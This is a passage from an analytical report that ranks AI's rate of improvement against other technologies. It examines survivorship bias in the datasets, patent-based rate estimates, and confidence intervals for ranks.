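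This calculation treats the volatility as known. Farmer and Lafond used a t-test, which estimates the volatility from the same yearly changes, but the difference hardly affects the answer.

Longer records reduce the problem. The table keeps the true rate at 0.03 and the volatility at 0.10:

| Yearly changes | Cutoff | Share that pass | Average measured rate of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.045 | 33% | 0.069 |
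| 16 | 0.032 | 47% | 0.051 |
| 32 | 0.023 | 66% | 0.040 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 87% | 0.033 |

A short series is most likely to fail because its large standard error raises the cutoff. With eight changes, the cutoff is above the true rate, so a technology needs good luck to pass. With 64, the cutoff is about half the true rate, so a technology fails only with quite bad luck.

By design, the test also passes one in ten technologies that aren't improving at all. With eight yearly changes and the same volatility, those that pass would have an average measured rate of 0.06. The real share that passes is probably higher, because the test assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. If shocks carry over as strongly as in Farmer and Lafond's preferred model, the standard error is 1.38 times as large as the test assumes. With a long record, about 18% of the technologies with no true improvement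 would then pass.

The test hardly affects fast technologies. If the true rate is 0.50 and the volatility is 0.40, about 99% pass even with eight yearly changes, and the average measured rate of those that pass is still 0.50. The test therefore mainly distorts the lower part of a ranking.

The distortion in Farmer and Lafond's set is probably modest. About two thirds of the 53 technologies passed the test for inclusion so easily that the reported probability rounds to zero, so slightly worse luck would not have removed them. Inflated rates are more likely among short, borderline series such as the one for sorbitol, a sweetener, which has eight observations and would have failed if its rate of 0.03 had been slightly lower.

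### A study that looked for sudden jumps

AI Impacts selected technologies very differently because it was looking for sudden jumps in progress. It wanted to know how often they happen, to help judge whether AI might advance abruptly.

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. The group then chose cases that seemed likely to contain a jump and had easy-to-collect data. The researchers dropped many suggestions because they could not find suitable figures, and about fifty were still waiting for a full investigation in December 2019.

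The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year, then gained 200 units in the five years after its last measurement. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. A jump of at least 100 years counted as large. It counted as robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

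Grace reports that 32% of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. Because the group had looked for such trends, she treats this as an upper bound at best for technologies in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 technologies chosen roughly at random and found big jumps in 4 to 12 of them, or 8 to 24%. The two studies may define a big jump differently, so the difference between their figures isn't a precise measure of selection bias.

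Three of AI Impacts' ten largest robust jumps are in measures of a kind Lienhard rejected: the height of the Pyramid of Djoser, the size of the *Great Eastern* and the span of the George Washington Bridge. Lienhard wanted to study steady improvement and saw size for its own sake as a distraction. AI Impacts found that trends in the size of objects had more than twice as many jumps as the average trend.

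Explosives are also ideal for a study of jumps but a poor fit for any dataset built to measure steady exponential improvement. Over about a thousand years, their power relative to the same weight of TNT rose from around 0.5 to 2, a rate of 0.0014 a year. The first nuclear weapons then raised it to around 4,500.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, appear in both collections. The highest temperature at which one worked rose from around 30 kelvin in 1986 to over 90 the following year, which AI Impacts counted as a large jump. Triulzi and Magee give superconductors a rate of 0.095, based on seven measurements from 1970 to 1995. At that rate, the logarithm of performance would rise by about 2.4 in 25 years. The single jump accounts for roughly 1.1 of this, so one lucky discovery can make up much of what looks like a steady rate. Superconductors also have the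 lowest R² of the 30 domains, at 0.73.

Selecting for jumps didn't produce any for AI. Grace's group examined two AI trends, including computer chess, and neither contained a substantial jump.

### What the compilers wanted the data for

Farmer and Lafond had a reasonable basis for their filter. They wanted to forecast improving technologies, and they said so when they removed the 13 series. An investor deciding whether solar modules will keep getting cheaper already knows that they have been getting cheaper for decades, so the history of other improving technologies is more relevant to that decision than the history of crude oil. Farmer and Lafond also published the rates of all 66 series, so anyone ranking technologies can put the 13 back.

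Nagy and colleagues had a similar purpose, which was to compare several proposed laws of technological progress. This required many series, so they accepted all the data that met their few conditions. They argue that including many independent datasets helps to make errors random instead of systematic. This is a good argument about measurement errors, which can cancel out when some are too high and others too low. But adding more successful technologies doesn't correct for the absence of failed ones.

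The filter has a drawback even for forecasting. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts from past dates, but they chose the technologies using each full record, including the forecast years. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would show a significant improvement by the end of the record. The filter removed 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose cost in the United States experts underestimated by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

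## How missing technologies would move AI's rank

Some of the technologies missing from the datasets improved slowly or failed, while others improved quickly but never sold or didn't last. Adding the slow ones to a ranking would make AI look better, but adding the fast ones could make it look worse.

A ranking gives AI a position counted from the top, and it also shows what share of the other technologies are slower than AI. Adding technologies can change one of these without the other:

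| Technologies added | AI's position from the top | Share of others slower than AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than AI | Stays the same | Rises |
| Faster than AI | Falls | Falls |
| A mix like the technologies already listed | Usually falls | Stays about the same |

AI's rank depends partly on how many technologies it is compared with. If one technology in ten improves faster than AI, AI ranks second in a comparison with ten others and eleventh in a comparison with a hundred, though it improves faster than 90% of them in both cases. Ranking first is therefore much stronger evidence that AI improves unusually fast when the list is long.

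### Putting the 13 series back

Farmer and Lafond removed 13 cost series, the fastest of which improved at only 0.05 a year, so restoring them doesn't change the rank of any technology that improved faster.

The table below adds three entries to the cost set, one at a time: AI's algorithmic efficiency, at 1.04 a year; computing, at its average rate since 1850; and the small part of AI's efficiency gain that does not depend on the size of the training run.

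| Newcomer | Rate | Position with 53 series | Slower series | Position with all 66 | Slower series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's algorithmic efficiency | 1.04 | 1st | 53 of 53 (100%) | 1st | 66 of 66 (100%) |
| Computing, 1850–2006 | 0.19 | 6th | 48 of 53 (91%) | 6th | 61 of 66 (92%) |
| AI's gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | about 15th | 39 of 53 (74%) | about 15th | 52 of 66 (79%) |

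The 13 series only lengthen the list for a technology in first place. They matter slightly more for lower-ranked technologies. Adding a hundred of the flat-priced minerals that Farmer and Lafond mention would leave computing in sixth place, but computing would then be improving faster than 97% of the other entries.

Five of the 66 series improve faster than 0.19. If the missing technologies resemble the recorded ones, a hundred of them would include about eight above that rate. Computing would fall from sixth to about fourteenth, but it would still improve faster than 92% of the list.

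No series in the set improves faster than 1.04, so the same calculation predicts no change for AI. But 66 technologies are too few to rule out rare faster ones. Even if they were a random sample, finding none faster than AI would be consistent with up to about 4% of all technologies being faster. A hundred missing technologies could then include four faster ones, which would put AI fifth. Since the set is not a random sample, the true share could be higher.

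### Fast progress before anyone sells the product

Funk and Magee's *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015) provides direct evidence that technologies can improve quickly without customers, and examines how this happens. According to Funk's later summary in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology), the study covered 13 technologies based on recent science, and most of the rapid improvement depended on new materials that made better use of some physical effect.

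A laboratory can find such a material, measure it, and replace it with a better one the following year. Performance rises each time, but nobody has built a factory or set a price. A technology at this stage can't enter a cost dataset, though it could enter a performance dataset if the laboratory publishes its measurements and whoever compiles the dataset looks for them.

Adding Funk and Magee's 13 technologies to a list that AI leads would move AI from first to fourteenth at most, and only if all 13 were missing from the list and improving faster than AI. The real effect is probably smaller. Funk and Magee were studying rapid improvement, so their cases can't show how common it is among unsold technologies. Laboratories also abandon many slow projects, and including those would raise the share of technologies slower than AI.

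Laboratory rates can also be high because performance starts low, as on an S-curve. If a new type of solar cell goes from 1% to 10% efficiency in ten years, and then to 20% in the next ten, its improvement rate falls from 0.23 to 0.07. A list that includes only the first decade may rank it near the top for a reason that has little to do with its long-term prospects.

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of a fast technology without a market. AI Impacts recorded a jump in their explosive power that, spread over ten years, gives a rate of 0.77, which would rank second in the cost set. But a single jump can't give a reliable yearly rate, whatever period it is spread over.

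### Minimum record lengths

Minimum record lengths, such as the ten years that Nagy and colleagues set, exclude another group of potentially fast technologies. A ten-year minimum rules out a six-year-old technology, however fast it improves, as well as one that improved quickly for six years before its developers abandoned it.

A dataset with a ten-year minimum excludes the technologies whose records most resemble AI's. Anyone who compares a shorter AI trend, such as METR's, with such a dataset exempts AI alone from the rule. If young technologies tend to improve fastest, as the S-curve implies, the rule removes many of AI's strongest competitors.

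The rule is still useful because short records can produce high rates by luck. Suppose fifty young technologies all improve at a true rate of 0.30, with a volatility of 0.25. If each has only three yearly changes, the highest measured rate will average about 0.62, enough for second place in the cost set. With twelve changes each, it will average about 0.46. Dropping the rule would therefore add some technologies that only look fast along with some that are. It would be fairer to apply the same minimum record length to every technology, including AI, and see how the ranking changes with different minimums.

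### How finance researchers measure survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is easier to measure in finance because researchers can often trace the funds and companies that disappeared. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2025) explains that mutual funds often close after poor results and then vanish from commonly used databases.

Researchers measure the bias by listing every fund that existed at some past date and calculating returns for all of them, including those that later closed. The bias is the survivors' average return minus the average for the whole list. Ranse reports that researchers studying American mutual funds have estimated it at roughly 1 to 2 percentage points a year, and that Elton, Gruber and Blake found in 1996 that it grows with the length of the study.

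Ranse applied the same idea to an index of smaller Indian companies. The stock exchange publishes only the current members, so Ranse reconstructed past membership from daily trading files, which include companies that later left the exchange. Ranse estimated from these files that 1,437 companies had belonged to the index between 2016 and 2025, of which 252 were still members. The current members returned 26.17% a year, compared with 21.23% for the full group. Over nine years, money would grow about eightfold at the first rate but less than sixfold at the second.

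Of the 1,437 missing companies, about 16% had left the exchange and 33% had shrunk too much for the index, but another 33% had grown too large for it. Leaving out these successes probably lowered the survivors' average, while leaving out the failures raised it. The gap of 4.94 points is the net effect. Technology datasets could also be missing both failures and fast improvers.

The exact gap is uncertain. Ranse didn't have past figures for the companies' market value and used the value of shares traded instead. In one check, Ranse also reports a perfect match with all 252 current members, which is puzzling because the selection rule picks 250 companies.

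Applying a correction from finance to technologies would be a mistake, because nobody has a list of every technology that engineers were developing in, say, 1976 to compare with the survivors. Unlike closed funds, abandoned technologies also rarely leave a yearly record up to the end.

The size of the bias depends on which members drop out and how much their rates differ. If the slowest half of a group disappears and the rates follow a bell curve, the survivors' average will be 0.8 standard deviations too high. If members disappear for reasons unrelated to their rates, the average won't be biased. Funds mostly close because of poor returns, but technologies can be missing because they failed, because they were too new, or because nobody measured them.

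AI's position from the top depends on how many missing technologies improve faster than AI, but even a correct estimate of the bias in the average doesn't give that number. Ranse's gap is about 0.04 a year in logarithmic terms, and subtracting it from every rate in the cost set would leave the technologies in the same order, with AI's algorithmic efficiency still ahead of DNA sequencing.

### Estimating the missing rates from patents

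Researchers can use patents to study technologies that lack performance records, because a patent stays on file even if the product fails. Benson and Magee found a correlation of 0.76 between technologies' known improvement rates and a patent measure. The measure combined how often later patents cite a technology's patents with how soon those citations arrive.

*Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020) compared several possible predictors of improvement rates using 30 technologies. The best was centrality, which reflects how many chains of citations pass through a patent. Singh, Triulzi and Magee then used centrality for the 1,757 estimates in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*.

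The method has several steps:

1. Sort the patents into domains. Singh and colleagues grouped patents by the overlap between American and international patent classes, which identifies a technology more precisely than either system alone.
2. Connect the patents by their citations and count the chains that pass through each one. If three chains lead into a patent from older work and four lead out to newer work, it lies on 3 × 4 = 12 chains.
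3. Correct for citation habits, since patents in some fields cite far more than patents in others. A computer shuffles the citations 1,000 times while preserving the number between each pair of classes and years. The corrected score is the number of standard deviations by which a patent's real count exceeds its average in the shuffled networks.
4. Rank each patent's score against those of other patents from the same year, on a scale from 0 to 1. This reduces the advantage of older patents, which have had more time to collect citations.
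5. Average the results in each domain, and fit a line relating this average to the logarithm of the improvement rate in the 30 domains with measured rates.
6. Use the line to estimate rates for all the other domains.

New patents have received few citations, so Triulzi and colleagues used the centrality of the older patents that each recent patent cites. Singh and colleagues instead used each patent's own centrality and left out patents less than three years old.

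Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, give the fitted line for the version based on cited patents. Leaving out a correction for converting from logarithms, it is

rate = exp(6.22c − 4.97),

where c is the domain's average centrality. The estimated rate is 0.16 when c is 0.5, 0.54 when c is 0.7, and 1.87 when c is 0.9. Each increase of 0.1 in centrality multiplies the rate by about 1.9, so small errors in centrality matter a lot for the fastest technologies.

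The number of patents is a much worse guide to how fast a technology improves. Rezazadegan and colleagues found 1,769 patents for magnetic resonance imaging and 2,493 for wind turbines, but imaging has improved much faster. Singh and colleagues suggest that technologies with central patents may benefit more from progress in other fields.

### Where AI falls in the patent estimates

In their 2020 preprint, Singh and colleagues estimated that 1,757 technologies improve at rates from 1.9 to 228.8% a year. In the published version, which MIT News describes, the top estimate is 216% and a different technology ranks first.

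All of the preprint's 20 fastest domains are types of software, which is almost absent from the measured datasets. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-term performance in software or clinical medicine. If the preprint's estimates are roughly right, the measured datasets are missing many of the fastest technologies. AI might no longer rank first if they were included, because the top estimate is about twice AI's measured efficiency rate of 1.04.

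However, the 20 domains may not be 20 separate technologies. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means for the Future* (2021) observes that the ten fastest all seem closely related. Farmer and Lafond removed near-duplicates from their cost dataset for this reason. Splitting one fast-improving field into ten domains can push AI down ten places for what is arguably a single technology.

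AI has no domain of its own in the study. One of the closest matches, labelled 715G06N, combines an American class for user interfaces and document display with an international class that includes neural networks. It improves at an estimated 182.3% a year. If this is a logarithmic rate, as seems likely, performance improves about sixfold every year. The estimate for image analysis, which includes some uses of AI, is much lower at 42.1%, but still well above most domains. Robotics improves at 18.5% a year, close to the average of 19%, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Supply Side Liberal quotes.

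Rezazadegan and colleagues applied the method to AI directly. They used patent classes and keywords to find 19,978 American AI patents granted up to September 2020. Many patents mention AI only as background, so the researchers searched the abstracts and legal claims instead of the full text. They then estimated rates for different branches of AI:

| Branch of AI | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Natural language generation | 1.96 |
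| Predictive analytics | 1.38 |
| Dialogue | 1.20 |
| Rule-based machine learning | 0.92 |
| Robotics | 0.59 |
| Computer vision | 0.47 |
| Brain-computer interfaces | 0.10 |

They also compared AI as a whole with the 30 measured technologies. AI came second, behind optical telecommunication, which puts AI's estimated rate between 0.50 and 0.65. This is lower than the rates for algorithmic efficiency suggest. The ranking also compares an estimate for AI with measurements of the other technologies, and estimates and measurements have very different errors.

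The definition of a domain makes a large difference to its measured rate. Robotics has a rate of 0.59 when the researchers count only AI patents, but about 0.19 in the study of all technologies. The rates for computer vision and image analysis, 0.47 and 0.42, are much closer.

### How large the prediction errors are

Triulzi and colleagues report that centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in improvement rates among the 30 technologies. That is somewhat more than the 58% implied by Benson and Magee's correlation of 0.76. The remaining 36% is unexplained, so the typical error in a predicted rate is about 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) times the spread of the rates themselves.

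This is enough for a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The measured rates run from 0.012 to 0.651, and a range that wide among 30 technologies suggests that their logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1. The typical prediction error is then about 0.6 in the logarithm of the rate. A 95% range would extend from about a third of the estimate to a little over three times it:

| Domain | Estimated rate | Rough 95% range |
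|---|---|---|
| Natural language generation | 1.96 | 0.59 to 6.5 |
| 715G06N | 1.82 | 0.55 to 6.0 |
| Robotics, AI patents only | 0.59 | 0.18 to 1.9 |
| Image analysis | 0.42 | 0.13 to 1.4 |
| Robotics, all technologies study | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.6 |

The upper limits for the first two domains are not believable, since a rate of 6.0 would mean a 400-fold improvement every year. But the lower limits show that the top of the patent ranking is very uncertain. A domain with an estimate of 1.82 could be improving more slowly than hard disks, at 0.58.

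For AI as a whole, a similar range around the middle of 0.50 to 0.65 would run from about 0.17 to 1.9. AI could then rank anywhere from first to below eleventh among the 30 measured technologies. Second place is a reasonable best guess, but the method can't distinguish it from many other ranks.

Estimates for the fastest domains also depend on extrapolating the formula above beyond the measured data. The fastest of the 30 measured technologies improves at a rate of 0.65, which corresponds to a centrality of about 0.73. A rate of 2.16 would require a centrality of about 0.92. No measured technology shows whether the relationship still holds at that level, and none of the 30 is software.

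### Does the patent method remove survivorship bias?

Triulzi and colleagues tested the predictors by fitting them to 15 randomly chosen technologies and predicting the improvement rates of the other 15. They did this 100 times for each year from 1975 to 2015, using only the patents available by that year. Centrality had the strongest and most stable relationship with improvement rates. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual technologies among the 30.

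But all 30 technologies had lasted long enough, or attracted enough attention, for someone to measure them. Testing the method on half of them can't show whether it works for technologies that failed. Suppose domains with a centrality of 0.7 split evenly into successes that improve at 0.54 and failures that improve at 0.05. If only the successes had performance records, the method would predict 0.54 for both groups, although their average is about 0.30 and the failures' patents are in the dataset.

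The formula also can't produce a negative rate, because an exponential is always positive. No value of centrality could therefore reproduce the rising cost of nuclear electricity. As a result, the method can't fully restore the failures missing from other datasets, though this affects the bottom of the ranking more than the top.

Small and new technologies are also still missing. The 1,757 domains cover 97% of American patents, but Singh and colleagues dropped about 10,000 other possible domains because each had fewer than 100 patents. Many of these are probably accidental combinations of patent classes, though some could be emerging or abandoned technologies. The 100-patent minimum therefore has some of the same effect as a minimum record length.

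AI's patent record is incomplete. Rezazadegan and colleagues note that nobody patented backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, although Google patented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Companies also release important AI software openly without patenting it, or keep their methods secret. Patents take years to process, and the study's data end in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT became widely used. The researchers say their estimates apply mainly to industrial, patented AI.

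The results for deep learning are a mixed test of the method. Rezazadegan and colleagues found that neural networks and deep learning had a below-average rate of improvement among AI's technical branches, and suggested that the need for computing power could slow their progress. Since then, language models built with deep learning have set the records in METR's series. However, the method gave its highest rate to natural language generation, the field in which those models became known.

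Measured rates for AI can't provide a strict test either. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency for natural language generation fall roughly between 0.59 and 6.5, a range wide enough to include almost any fast technology.

Supply Side Liberal suggests a better test: choose domains at random and study their productivity in detail. The sample would include technologies that nobody had a particular reason to measure, and would show whether the method overestimates them. It would need plenty of software to help with AI's rank, and researchers would first have to agree on how to measure software performance.

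## How wide the interval for AI's rank is

AI's algorithmic efficiency ranks first in the cost set, with an estimated rate of 1.04 a year. A rank interval shows which other ranks are also consistent with the data, given the errors in the estimated rates for AI and the technologies it is ranked against.

Estimating an interval for a technology's rank by checking which error bars overlap with the one around its rate makes the rank look more uncertain than it is. If two rates each have an independent standard error of 0.10, the standard error of their difference is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14. Checking for overlap in effect adds the two errors, giving 0.20.

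### From differences to ranks

*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) calculates rank intervals directly from the differences between estimates. In its simulations, another method, based on separate error bars, sometimes gave intervals more than twice as wide.

They illustrate the method with five American commuting zones, which are groups of neighbouring counties. The zones are ranked by upward mobility, measured by the incomes that children from poorer families earn as adults.

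| Rank | Zone | Estimated mobility | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 |
| 2 | Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 |
| 4 | Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 |
| 5 | Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 |

To find the rank interval for Trenton:

1. Calculate the difference between Trenton and each other zone. Trenton is 0.175 below Linton, 0.010 below Gordon, 0.020 above Jordan and 0.102 above Albany.
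2. Put an interval around each difference, wide enough that all four intervals are correct at once 95% of the time.
3. Count the zones that are surely higher or surely lower, meaning that the whole interval is on one side of zero. Linton is surely higher and Albany is surely lower. Gordon and Jordan could be either.
4. Trenton's best possible rank is one plus the number of zones surely higher, which is second. Its worst is the total number of zones minus the number surely lower, which is fourth.

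The second step corrects for making many comparisons. An ordinary 95% interval is wrong one time in twenty, so comparing a technology with 53 others creates many chances for error. Mogstad and colleagues simulate the estimation errors a thousand times and record the largest error in any of the differences each time, measured in standard errors. They then use the value that this largest error exceeds in only 5% of the simulations as the multiplier for all the intervals.

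*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes software that does these calculations. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the same method to language models.

The method's guarantee is only approximate for small samples. Mogstad and colleagues tested it with 100 or 200 observations per population, while a typical technology record has about 15 yearly changes. In some cases where many populations were nearly equal, as the slow technologies in the cost set are, their intervals contained the true ranks slightly less often than they should have. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets for a Broad Class* (2025) develops rank intervals designed to hold for small samples too.

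### Why a simple bootstrap fails near ties

A more familiar approach is the bootstrap. An analyst adds random errors to the estimated rates, ranks the technologies again, and repeats this many times. The interval for AI's rank is the range that covers most of its simulated ranks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has used a bootstrap to report ranges of ranks for its international school tests.

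The bootstrap works badly when some of the true values are equal or nearly so. Suppose eleven technologies have the same true rate. None is faster than any other, so by Mogstad and colleagues' definition they all rank first. Their measured rates still differ by chance, and the bootstrap treats those differences as real. A technology whose measured rate is low by chance will come out slower than at least one of the others in nearly every simulation, so the bootstrap wrongly excludes first place from that technology's interval.

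Mogstad and colleagues prove that a one-sided bootstrap interval is reliable for two populations but not for more. When all the populations are tied, the chance that the interval contains the true rank falls towards zero as their number grows. Their formula implies that an interval meant to contain the true rank 95% of the time would do so at most 75% of the time with eleven tied technologies, and at most 53% of the time with fifty.

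The cost set has plenty of near ties, since the 48 slowest improving technologies all have rates between 0.01 and 0.12.

### Rankings of countries and neighbourhoods

Mogstad and colleagues applied their method to the 2018 results of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Ranks were fairly certain at the top and bottom but less certain in the middle. Estonia came first of 36 countries in reading, with a rank interval of first to fifth, and only eight countries could have been in the top three. In an example from *csranks*, the United Kingdom's rank in mathematics could be from 7th to 23rd.

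The results for American neighbourhoods depended heavily on the measure. Among the 50 largest commuting zones, San Francisco ranked first for upward mobility and was almost certainly in the top two. But that measure doesn't show whether a place helps children or attracts families whose children would do well anywhere. A second measure avoids this problem because it is based on families that moved, but its estimates are much noisier. Seattle ranked first on that measure, but the interval for its rank ran from 1st to 38th, and none of the 50 zones could be ruled out of the top five.

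An experiment in the Seattle area had already used a ranking like this to help low-income families move to census tracts (small neighbourhoods) whose estimated mobility was in roughly the top third. Mogstad and colleagues found that all but two of the area's 397 tracts could belong in the top third. The families may therefore have moved to places no better than the ones they left.

In the national ranking of commuting zones, the top and bottom ranks were again the most certain because the estimates there were further apart, even though their standard errors were not especially small. The same is true of the fast technologies in the cost set.

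### AI among 53 improving technologies

The ranking of AI below is this report's own calculation. It adds AI's algorithmic efficiency to the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's cost set, making 54 in all.

AI's efficiency rate comes from a fitted equation rather than a yearly series, so its volatility has to be predicted. Farmer and Lafond's line gives a volatility of 0.02 + 0.76 × 1.04, or 0.81. With ten yearly changes, the standard error of the rate is 0.81/√10, or 0.26. Allowing for autocorrelation multiplies this by 1.38, to 0.35.

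A 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the estimate when volatility is estimated from ten yearly changes. The table uses this multiple for AI and holds the other technologies' rates fixed. It also includes the range Ho and colleagues published, a halving time of 2 to 22 months.

| Source of the interval | Interval for AI's rate | Faster technologies at the low end | Rank interval |
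|---|---|---|---|
| Ten changes, independent shocks | 0.46 to 1.62 | DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors | 1 to 4 |
| Ten changes, autocorrelated shocks | 0.24 to 1.84 | Those three, DRAM, laser diodes | 1 to 6 |
| Published range of 2 to 22 months | 0.38 to 4.2 | DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, DRAM | 1 to 5 |

AI's rate is very uncertain in all three rows, yet its rank never falls below sixth, because the cost set has a gap between laser diodes, at 0.36, and polyester fibre, at 0.12. Any rate in that gap ranks sixth. AI's membership of the group of fast technologies above the gap is therefore more certain than its rank within that group.

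The gap is specific to this set. Among Triulzi and Magee's 30 performance domains, an AI rate of 0.24 would rank twelfth or lower.

The rank interval also depends on AI's predicted volatility. With independent shocks, the interval would shrink to first or second if AI's volatility were 0.6 times the prediction, the ratio for transistors, and would be first to sixth if it were 1.26 times, the ratio for DNA sequencing.

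### Letting the other rates vary

The other technologies' rates are also estimates, so the table below uses the method of differences, which combines the standard errors of AI's rate and the other technology's rate in each comparison. The last two columns divide AI's lead by the standard error of the difference.

| Rival | AI's lead | Standard error | Lead in standard errors, independent shocks | Lead in standard errors, autocorrelated shocks |
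|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Transistors | 0.54 | 0.26 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| DRAM | 0.59 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Laser diodes | 0.68 | 0.27 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Polyester fibre | 0.92 | 0.26 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Carbon black (the slowest) | 1.03 | 0.26 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Except in the comparison with DNA sequencing, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the estimate for AI. The standard error for transistors is 0.04, and combining it with AI's raises the total by about 1%.

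AI is surely faster than a rival if its lead exceeds the multiplier from the second step of the method. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the 53 comparisons, which gives a multiplier of 3.3. With autocorrelated shocks, AI would not be surely faster even than carbon black, and its rank interval would cover all 54 places.

But that correction is much too strict here because the comparisons share AI's error. If AI's measured rate is 0.3 too high, all 53 of its leads are 0.3 too high. The comparisons therefore tend to be right or wrong together, so adding more creates few new chances for a mistake. Allowing for this lowers the multiplier to about 2.3 if the volatilities are known exactly. The multiplier is about 2.8 if AI's volatility is as uncertain as one estimated from ten changes.

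| Shocks | Rank interval, volatilities known | Rank interval, AI's volatility uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 to 5 | 1 to 6 |
| Autocorrelated | 1 to 6 | 1 to about 35 |

A small change in the assumptions makes the last result very different from the others. With a multiplier of 2.8 and autocorrelated shocks, the low end of AI's rate is about 0.05, which is inside the crowded group of slow technologies. Small changes in rate make large differences to rank there, so the rank of 35 could easily be off by ten places. AI probably belongs to the fast group, but with ten years of data this is not certain under the most cautious assumptions.

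### Faster and slower AI rates

Some newer estimates of AI's rate are higher than 1.04. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score. It measures how much the score rises with training computation within families of models built the same way, and attributes the remaining improvement in leading models to better algorithms. It estimates that the computation needed for a given score falls about sixfold a year, a rate of 1.79, which would put AI first by a wide margin.

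The range around that estimate is 1 to 50 times a year, but the lower figure is rounded. The paper's more detailed figures for the model family with the lowest result give about 1.3 times a year, a rate of 0.25. That rate ranks sixth, whereas a factor of exactly 1 would mean no improvement and put AI last. The rank interval is therefore again first to sixth.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher rate. It tracks the models that reach a given capability with the least training computation, and includes improvements made after the main training run. For 2023 to 2025, it estimates a gain of 16× to 60× per year, a rate of 2.8 to 4.1.

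A higher rate doesn't make AI's rank more certain if it comes from a shorter record. By Farmer and Lafond's line, the volatility of a fast technology is about 0.76 times its rate, r. The standard error is then about 0.76r/√m for a record of m yearly changes. Dividing r by this gives 1.3√m, so the number of standard errors between the rate and zero depends only on the length of the record. Ten changes put a fast technology about four standard errors above zero, whether its rate is 1 or 4. Two changes put it less than two standard errors above zero, which is too close to rule out the slow group. (This extends the line far beyond the fastest technology used to fit it, so it is only a rough guide.)

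AI ranks lower on some other measures. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips improves at a rate of 0.40 a year, which would rank fifth. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year when the amount of data and model size are fixed, a rate of 0.47 that would rank fourth. The table below treats each slower rate as if it came from ten yearly changes with independent shocks and holds the other technologies fixed.

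| AI measure | Rate | 95% interval | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress at fixed data and size | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.74 | 2 to 6 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 0.40 | 0.17 to 0.63 | 2 to 6 |
| Efficiency gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 | 6 to below 40 |

On these measures, AI would no longer rank first, even at the high end of the interval. Ten yearly changes is also too many to assume for the chips, because Epoch AI's series starts in 2023. With three changes, the interval for their rate would be at least as wide as 0.03 to 0.77, and their rank could be anywhere from second to below fortieth.

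The choice of measure therefore changes AI's rank as much as random error does. Tadepalli's average of four efficiency estimates has an interval of 0.42 to 2.02, which places AI between 1st and 5th.

### Correcting for picking AI because it looked fast

Mogstad and colleagues' interval for a single rank assumes the analyst chose which technology to study before seeing the results. People became interested in AI's rank partly because AI seemed to be improving quickly, so its measured rate probably includes some good luck.

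One solution is to calculate intervals for all the ranks at once, so that they remain valid whichever technology the analyst picks from the list. But this involves comparing 1,431 pairs of technologies, most of which don't share an error, and it raises the multiplier to between 3.3 and 4.0. With autocorrelated shocks, AI's lead over carbon black is only 2.9 standard errors, so AI's interval would cover the whole list. This method protects against picking any technology for any reason, which is more than the problem requires.

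Another solution is shrinkage, which moves an estimate towards the average of a comparison group. The less precise the estimate, the further it moves:

adjusted rate = M + B(r − M), where B = V / (V + s²)

Here r is the measured rate, s is its standard error, M is the group's average rate, and V is the variance of the group's true rates. As s grows, B falls from near 1 toward 0, and the adjusted rate moves from near r toward M.

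For the five fast technologies, M is 0.546. Their measured rates have a variance of 0.033, part of which is error. Subtracting the average squared standard error, 0.015, leaves a V of about 0.018. AI's standard error with independent shocks is 0.256, so s² is 0.066 and B is 0.22. AI's adjusted rate is about 0.65.

That would put AI second, behind DNA sequencing. But DNA sequencing also has an imprecise rate, and a fair comparison shrinks every technology:

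| Technology | Measured rate | Shrunk towards the five fast technologies | Shrunk towards all 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's algorithmic efficiency | 1.04 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| DRAM | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

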